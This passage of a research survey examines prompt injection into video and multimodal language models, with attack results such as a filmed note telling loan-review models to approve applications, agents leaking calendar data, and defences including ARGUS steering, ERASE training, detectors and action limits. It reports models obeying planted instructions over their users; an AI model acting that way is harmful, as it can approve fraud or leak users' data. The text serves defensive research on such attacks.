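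Obedience could account for the whole loss on video, even in the original test. The 3B model lost 17.8 points and followed the instruction at least partly in 29.0 per cent of cases. But these totals don't show that the model lost points on the same videos where it followed the instruction.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the inserted words changed the model's answers or whether the interruption alone was enough. They compared the 3B model's predictions for altered videos with its predictions for the same videos with black frames in place of the inserted text. In a set of 100 videos, blanking the text changed the model's most likely next token at 43 per cent of the positions in its answers. The text therefore had a large effect of its own. A developer who checks responses only for signs of the attacker's message would miss failures where the text only disrupts the answer.

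### Do larger and commercial models obey less?

The three-modality benchmark is weak evidence about the systems most people use. The video models in both studies have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the text fills the screen for three seconds, which few uploaders would risk in a video meant for human viewers. Neither study varied the frame rate. One of the videos lasts only about 12 seconds, so a three-second clip makes up a fifth of the altered version. In a ten-minute video, a sampler that takes 32 frames would usually miss the clip.

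Cui, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FCMBench-Video*, ran a more realistic test on nine models, two of them commercial. Their videos imitate the phone videos that loan applicants make of their documents for a remote check. To the end of each video, they added a two-second shot of a note with an instruction to disregard the documents and approve the application, filmed by hand in the same style as the documents. They asked the models for either an immediate decision or a written analysis followed by a decision. The table shows the attack success rate for seven of the models, which they define as the percentage of videos in which the note changed the model's decision.

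| Model | Chinese documents: immediate | With analysis | English documents: immediate | With analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 12 | 45 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 97 | 77 | 61 | 56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80 | 63 | 61 | 77 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68 | 53 | 95 | 49 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 45 | 41 | 87 | 58 |
| Kimi-VL | 94 | 100 | 92 | 100 |

Commercial models are not always safe. Gemini had the lowest rates when asked for an immediate decision, but the note usually changed the decisions of Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Larger size doesn't consistently help either, as results for the two Qwen3-VL models show. The newest model, Qwen3.5-27B, did much better than both, which suggests that training matters more than size.

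Analysing the documents first lowered the rate for most models but raised it sharply for Gemini. Perhaps Gemini sometimes copied the note into its analysis and then treated the request as one of its own reasons, but the scores alone can't confirm that. Qwen3.5-27B reasons before answering by default, so it did some analysis even when asked for an immediate decision.

Some of the highest rates may have little to do with obedience. Kimi-VL scored zero on the benchmark's questions about what the documents contained, so it may have tended to approve regardless of the note. Cui and colleagues also caution that the note always comes last, and a model may give more weight to the most recent input. Putting the same note at the start of some videos would help to separate the effect of its position from obedience.

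Ovis2.5-9B takes one frame every two seconds, so a note shown for two seconds appears in about one of the frames it receives. The note still changed the model's decision on 87 per cent of the English videos when the model answered immediately, which suggests that one frame can be enough for a written request to work.

The evidence on OpenAI's models comes from media other than video. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested eleven models with spoken instructions introduced in six ways. GPT-4o's audio model and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were vulnerable to more of these than lighter models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A more capable model may understand speech better and follow instructions more readily, which would help the attacker as well as the user.

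Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, put instructions in bright purple text on photographs and showed the photographs to GPT-4-turbo, now an old model. Twelve wordings succeeded 73 to 100 per cent of the time. The model received no question from a user, which may partly explain why the rates are so much higher than on the three-modality benchmark, where the planted instruction competes with the user's.

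Larger text was much more effective in these photographs. In a second test, which used eight of the best wordings, the success rate was 38 per cent at the largest font size, 10 per cent at two-thirds of that size and 1 per cent at half. Small overlay text in a corner of a video would probably also be less effective than a full-screen clip.

### What can the system do after it reads the video?

The same obeyed instruction can be a nuisance in one product and a serious breach in another:

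- A summariser can only write text. An obeyed instruction gives the user a wrong or biased summary, or one with an advertisement or a fraudulent link.
- A reviewer makes a decision. The uploader might get a banned video past moderation, or a loan approved without valid documents, and nobody may read the answer that led to it.
- An agent with access to private data and a way to send messages could pass on a user's files or calendar.
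- An agent that can buy, delete or publish things could do so before the user knows that anything is wrong.

Low success rates offer less protection where an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 9 per cent chance of success, as it did for Gemini when it analysed English documents first, ten independent attempts have about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.4 per cent per attempt, that chance is about 4 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that rejects one note will probably reject a similar one, but an attacker can also learn from each rejection.

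The risk is greater with agents because they collect material on their own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker only has to put content where the agent will read it, without needing access to the conversation between user and agent. The survey cites benchmarks in which attacks on agents with several tools succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, but these results are not for video.

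No published test seems to have attacked a tool-using agent through the pictures or sound of a video. The closest demonstrations each did only part of this. Rehberger's YouTube instruction reached ChatGPT as a typed transcript and changed only what ChatGPT wrote. Trail of Bits got Gemini's command-line tool to send out calendar data, but used a still image and a setting that let the tool act without confirmation. An agent that took video input and could act without confirmation would have both weaknesses.

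In Gemini's agentic mode, planted text might also lead the model to skip a scene by changing which parts of the video it loads. Nobody seems to have tested this either.

The hardest cases arise when the user wants the agent to act on the video. For example, a user might ask an agent to watch a cooking video and order everything the recipe needs. A caption that names an expensive brand of salt could be the cook's honest advice or a paid placement, and the user's request arguably covers buying it. Better recognition of planted instructions wouldn't settle whether the agent should buy it, but a spending limit or a request for confirmation would at least limit the cost of a wrong guess.

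## How well do defences against injected text work, and what do they cost?

In published tests, models using any of several defences almost never obeyed instructions planted in videos, and the best defences reduced accuracy on the user's question only slightly. But the tests were limited to attacks that inserted a separate clip of text and didn't adapt to the defence. These defences also don't target false captions or omitted scenes, so developers still have to limit the harm a wrong answer can do.

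### Filtering the input

One defence is to check the text in the frames before the video language model reads it. Optical character recognition can extract the text, and a second model can then judge whether it contains an instruction. Li and Li (2026), in *MPIDetector*, tested a version for still images in which one general-purpose model both reads the picture and judges it, after seeing four worked examples. Its best accuracy was 99.28 per cent, and none of the three models they tried flagged a harmless image.

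However, the harmless images they describe were 1,000 photographs of yoga poses and 72 others. Photographs of yoga rarely contain text, so they don't show whether the detector would wrongly flag a subtitle, a recipe or a lecture slide, all of which can contain commands. False alarms matter because most videos contain no attack. Suppose one upload in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless videos. Out of 100,000 uploads, it would catch 99 attacks and flag 999 harmless videos.

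Another defence is to edit the text out of the video. Lu and colleagues had an editing model mark the planted text and fill in the background. For Qwen2-VL-7B, this lowered completion of the planted task from 28.2 to 1.5 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered videos from 37.6 to 32.9 per cent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing lowered accuracy even on attacked videos, from 41.8 to 36.0 per cent. Editing also added about 574 seconds of processing time per video.

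Removing planted text can delete true captions, because the two may share a font, colour and position, and both may be commands. Lu and colleagues instructed the editing model to keep genuine subtitles, even where planted text overlapped them. An attacker could exploit that rule by making planted text look like a subtitle, but a stricter rule would delete more true captions. The study doesn't report how many captions the model deleted, so some of the lost accuracy may come from other damage to the picture.

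Adding random noise takes about two milliseconds, but it works badly on video. When Hong and colleagues tried it on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, attack completion fell from 26.9 to 9.9 per cent, but accuracy on the user's task with clean video also fell, from 38.0 to 26.4 per cent. On the 7B version, attack completion rose from 16.3 to 27.7 per cent. The planted text was in large, high-contrast letters on a plain screen, so the noise probably hid more of the scene than of the text.

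Applications that pass on typed transcripts can also convert them into images. *Render Before Reading* (2026) does this with untrusted text, on the theory that models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from typed words. The method substantially lowered attack success across ten models in tests with documents and tool-using agents. It can't be a complete defence for video, because the planted text in the video tests was already in image form and models still followed it. If the theory is right, pipelines that recognise text in the frames and paste it into the prompt may be making planted instructions more effective.

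### Steering the model while it answers

Lu and colleagues propose a defence called ARGUS, which changes the model's activations while the model is answering and does not alter the video. ARGUS relies on their probes, the classifiers that detect which instruction the model is following.

Each probe defines a direction from "following the planted instruction" to "following the user", and a defence can push the model's activations in that direction. Lu and colleagues found that a push just strong enough to stop the model obeying any planted instructions also made it worse at the user's task. More than one direction separates the two behaviours, since at least two probes at right angles to each other were over 95 per cent accurate. The researchers therefore froze the model and searched for the mix of directions that made the correct answer to the user's question most likely.

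The finished system has three stages:

1. Detection. Before the model writes its first token, a probe in an early layer checks whether the input contains an injection. If it finds none, the model answers as usual.
2. Steering. The system applies a fixed push for the first token. For each later token, it applies only as much as it needs.
3. Final check. At the last token, another probe checks which instruction the model followed. If it was the planted one, the system replaces the response with a refusal.

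The strength of the push for later tokens is:

strength = max(0, (s + τ) / ‖w‖²)

Here s is the probe's score, which is positive when the model is following the planted instruction, τ is a safety margin, and w is the probe's list of weights. If ‖w‖² is 1 and τ is 2, a score of 3 needs a push of 5. A score of −2.5 needs no push because it is already below −2.

In the original tests, ARGUS lowered completion on video from 28.2 to 0.1 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 15.4 to 0.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. User accuracy on attacked videos rose to 37.8 and 46.5 per cent, slightly above the undefended models' scores on unaltered videos. The defence added about 6 milliseconds per video. Without the final check, completion for Qwen2-VL-7B was only 0.8 per cent, so steering accounts for most of the reduction.

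Hong and colleagues, at the same university, later got similar results on video with the two Qwen2.5-Omni models. The rate at which the models carried out planted instructions fell to 0.8 and 0.4 per cent, and accuracy on users' questions about attacked videos was within 1.5 percentage points of its level on unaltered ones. On audio, ARGUS also blocked nearly every planted instruction, but the 3B model answered only 33.1 per cent of users' questions correctly, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered recordings.

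Hong and colleagues also tested the video version of ARGUS on six other sets of questions, and average accuracy fell from 58.5 to 24.3 per cent. On school mathematics problems it fell from 74.8 to 0.2 per cent. Accuracy on the one set of video questions fell only from 50.8 to 48.4 per cent. They attribute the losses largely to refusals by the final check.

These losses may be overstated, because the rerun applied the final check to answers generated beforehand, whereas the original design runs it only if the first stage has detected an injection. Either way, a developer should test such a defence on ordinary requests that look nothing like its training data. ARGUS also needs access to a model's activations, so customers who can use a model only through a company's service can't add it.

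### Training the model to answer as if the text were absent

ERASE, which Hong and colleagues propose, changes the model itself. Training works like this:

1. Take a video with a planted text clip, and make a second version in which black frames replace the clip. The two versions have the same length and differ nowhere else.
2. Make two copies of the model, and freeze one of them.
3. Give the other copy the attacked video and the user's question, and let it write an answer.
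4. Give the frozen copy the blacked-out video and the same question. At each point in the answer, compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to every possible next token.
5. Adjust the trained copy so that its probabilities move closer to those of the frozen one.

The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all possible next tokens v:

loss = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

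P is the frozen copy's probability and Q is the trained copy's. In this invented example, a user asks what the cook adds, and the planted text is an instruction to write an advertisement. Only three next words are possible, which keeps the sum short.

| Next word | Frozen copy, clip blacked out | Trained copy at the start | Trained copy later |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| sugar | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
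| buy | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Loss | – | 1.04 | 0.05 |

At the start of training, the loss is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.20) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70), or about 1.04. It reaches zero when the two columns match. Where the planted text doesn't affect the next word, the copies already agree, so training on that word doesn't directly change the model. After training, the model doesn't need black frames or information about where an injection might be.

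Two other training methods were developed for text. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) has the model write one answer to the user's request and another to the planted request, then trains it to prefer the first. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out that a single answer can carry out both requests, and that judging it as a whole doesn't identify the bad part.

SecOPD is closer to ERASE. A frozen copy of the model receives the input without the injection and scores each word the trained copy writes. The score is the log of the frozen copy's probability for that word minus the log of the trained copy's. In the example, "buy" would score ln 0.05 − ln 0.70 = −2.64 and "salt" would score ln 0.80 − ln 0.20 = +1.39, so training would discourage "buy" and encourage "salt". ERASE instead compares the probabilities of all possible words, including those the trained copy didn't choose.

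Hong and colleagues applied all three methods to video. They also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives each answer a single reward. The table gives percentages for 1,000 videos.

| Defence | 3B: planted task completed | User accuracy, attacked | User accuracy, unaltered | 7B: planted task completed | User accuracy, attacked | User accuracy, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
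| None | 26.9 | 20.2 | 38.0 | 16.3 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Noise | 9.9 | 18.0 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| GRPO | 12.3 | 30.5 | 39.8 | 11.9 | 31.3 | 36.2 |
| ARGUS | 0.8 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 0.4 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.1 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 37.2 |
| SecOPD | 0.0 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| ERASE | 0.0 | 39.4 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 39.4 | 39.7 |

Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and ERASE all nearly eliminate completion of planted instructions, so they differ mainly in accuracy on the user's task. On attacked videos, ERASE is more accurate than SecOPD by 2.8 points for the 3B model and 1.9 for the 7B, but differences this small could be due to chance in a test of this size. With 75 more varied planted instructions, the lead was only 0.1 and 1.5 points. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either ERASE or SecOPD for video.

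ERASE and ARGUS both block the attack, but the planted text influences the model less with ERASE. Blacking out the text changed the 3B model's most likely next token at 43 per cent of positions with no defence, 17 per cent with ARGUS, 9 per cent with Meta-SecAlign and 3 per cent with ERASE.

Training adds no computation when the model answers a question, but the developer needs many examples that contain attacks, and training can damage other abilities. The damage was small here. On the same six sets of other questions, the 3B model averaged 58.5 per cent undefended, 58.2 after ERASE training on video, 57.1 after SecOPD and 60.2 after Meta-SecAlign.

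### Would they withstand a determined attacker?

Even with no completions in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent by the usual statistical rule, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Hong and colleagues wrote the attacks in advance and used the same ones against every defence, whereas a real attacker could change an attack after seeing it fail.

Peng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Meta-SecAlign defence and tested it against fixed and adaptive text attacks. For the adaptive attacks, they trained another language model to defeat that particular defence, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked.

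| Text model | Fixed attacks | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | – | 9.0% |

Meta-SecAlign hardly helped against the adaptive attack. In a separate test of tool-using agents, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD looked about equally good against a fixed attack, which succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 4.7 per cent against SecOPD. Testing with a fixed attack can therefore miss a very large difference between defences. Hong and colleagues say they have not tested ERASE against adaptive attacks, and none of the video results in the table come from such a test.

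ERASE also depends on knowing during training exactly where the planted text is. That is easy when researchers insert the text as a separate clip. If the text lies on top of the scene, blacking it out also removes whatever is underneath, which may include evidence the frozen copy needs to answer. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The training and test videos both contained full-screen clips of text that differed only in their words, so a model could learn to ignore all full-screen text. That would be a serious fault in a model that summarises lectures, because slides look similar. ERASE training on video only slightly lowered the 3B model's score on a test of reading text in still images, from 81.9 to 80.7 per cent. But neither Lu and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report a test in which the answer appears only on a full-screen slide.

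### What has a near-perfect detector learned?

The detection stage of ARGUS raises the same doubt. It classified every test video correctly, but only the attacked videos contained an inserted text clip. A probe could get a perfect score by recognising the clip, regardless of the text it contained.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested for this kind of shortcut in an agent that reads web pages. They trained a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to distinguish ordinary screenshots from screenshots with a malicious banner. The probe's AUC was 0.998, meaning it had a 99.8% chance of scoring a random attacked screenshot higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

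They then changed only what was in the banner, keeping its place, shape and colour, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

| Content of the banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured block, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

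The probe detected gibberish as reliably as attacks and could not distinguish between them. It was evidently responding mostly to the presence of a banner with text on the page. The score of 0.718 for harmless instructions suggests that it may also have responded to the text's content.

When the researchers planted instructions in the typed text that accompanies a page, an even simpler shortcut separated attacked from clean examples perfectly: a classifier using four basic numbers, including how much longer the prompt had become. The probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771.

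Li and colleagues caution that they used one model and 20 test sessions, so the 0.489 could plausibly be anything from 0.33 to 0.65, and that they added the controls after seeing the first result. They tested screenshots rather than video, but the same controls would be easy to build for video, using a clip of scrambled text, a harmless slide and a blank clip, each with the same length and position as the planted clip. A detector that flags all three is no use on videos with title cards.

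### False captions and omitted scenes

A false caption contains no instruction, so a model that follows only the user's instructions can still believe that the cook added sugar, because using the caption looks like a reasonable way to answer the question. ARGUS steers between two instructions, but here there is only the user's. A developer could train ERASE on false captions by blacking them out for the frozen copy, but that might teach the model to ignore true captions as well. The method that encodes text and scene separately has already shown how serious a drawback that can be.

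Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) defend against false labels on still images by weakening the influence of text inside the image encoder (*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*). They add text to ordinary images at known positions. For each attention head in the last fifth of the encoder, they sample many random directions in its output and measure how strongly each direction depends on the parts of the image that contain text. They then suppress the heads that score unusually high on this measure. Finding these heads takes 1,280 images and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

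This defence works well on CLIP used as an image classifier. In a test of one mid-sized CLIP model on one set of photographs with false labels, it raised accuracy from 53.4 to 76.2 per cent and cut the share of answers that matched the false label from 42.0 to 14.4 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

The gains nearly disappear in complete vision-language models. Across seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, average accuracy on images with false text rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points, although the abstract calls the gains substantial. Accuracy on clean images changed by −0.3 to +0.6 points.

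One likely reason is that a CLIP classifier relies on a single vector for the whole image, and suppressing a few attention heads can keep the text out of that vector. A vision-language model instead receives tokens from every part of the image, including the parts that contain text. Liu and colleagues did not test their method on video, so it is not yet a practical defence against false captions there.

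Omitted scenes are a separate problem, because none of these defences makes the sampler pick more frames or preserves more detail in the ones it picks. The defences could help if someone planted an instruction not to mention a scene, but most of the omissions that Cao and colleagues measured happened without such an instruction.

ERASE might even make omission worse. It trains a model to answer as if an inserted clip were black. If this training generalises from clips of text to all inserted clips, the model could leave an inserted robbery out of its answer. There is no evidence that this happens, but anyone who trains a moderation model this way should test it on inserted scenes before and after training.

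### Limits on what the system may do

Peng and colleagues write that no comprehensive defence against prompt injection exists. They distinguish methods that change the model from methods that restrict the system around it, such as filters and limits on actions. Limits on actions can protect a system even when its developer can't change the model, and they work whether the error came from a planted instruction, a false caption or a missed scene.

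The most important limit is that the system should take no consequential action based on video content alone. The case for this rule rests mainly on design reasoning, since nobody seems to have measured its effect with video. But the calendar leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated worked with the tool set to act without user confirmation, which this rule would require.

Even a very good defence can let some attacks through. With the varied instructions, the 7B model trained with ERASE still completed 0.2 per cent of the planted tasks. At that rate, it would obey the planted instructions in about 20 of every 10,000 attacked videos, which matters far more if the model approves loans than if it writes summaries.

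Asking people to confirm a model's actions slows the work down, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. A developer could therefore reserve confirmation for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and have each request show where in the video the reason for the action came from. A person who sees that the reason came from a handwritten note at the end of a document video can judge the request quickly.

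Some evidence supports using a second model as a separate check, though not from video. Li and Li found that general-purpose models recognise many injected images when told to look for them. But the second model reads the same untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to plant instructions for it too. It is safer if the second model can return only "pass" or "hold", with no tools and no way to write to the user. A model from a different developer may also be less likely to fail on the same input, although the results for injected images don't measure that.

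Another check is to ask the same model twice, once with the transcript or caption track and once without, and to send the video to a person if the answers differ. This also covers false statements that contain no instruction. In Lin's surveillance clips, it would have exposed at least 27 of the incidents that the model missed because of invented transcripts. It roughly doubles the cost of each answer and will also flag videos where a true caption supplied something the picture didn't show. It can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

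Finally, the system should keep a record of the frames and text that the model received. This is also a design argument, but a record would have exposed the missing transcripts in the early version of Lin's study. It should include the time and size of each sampled frame, the exact transcript and caption text, their order in the prompt, the model version and the answer. If a moderator later finds a robbery that the model missed, the record shows whether the sampler skipped it or the model received it and left it out of its answer, and these two faults need different fixes.

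An operator who keeps the original file can usually recreate the frames from the frame times and processing settings. If the frames were sampled at random, the operator needs a record of the times because a second run will pick different ones. Stored frames and transcripts can contain faces, voices and documents, so the operator needs rules about who can see them and when to delete them.
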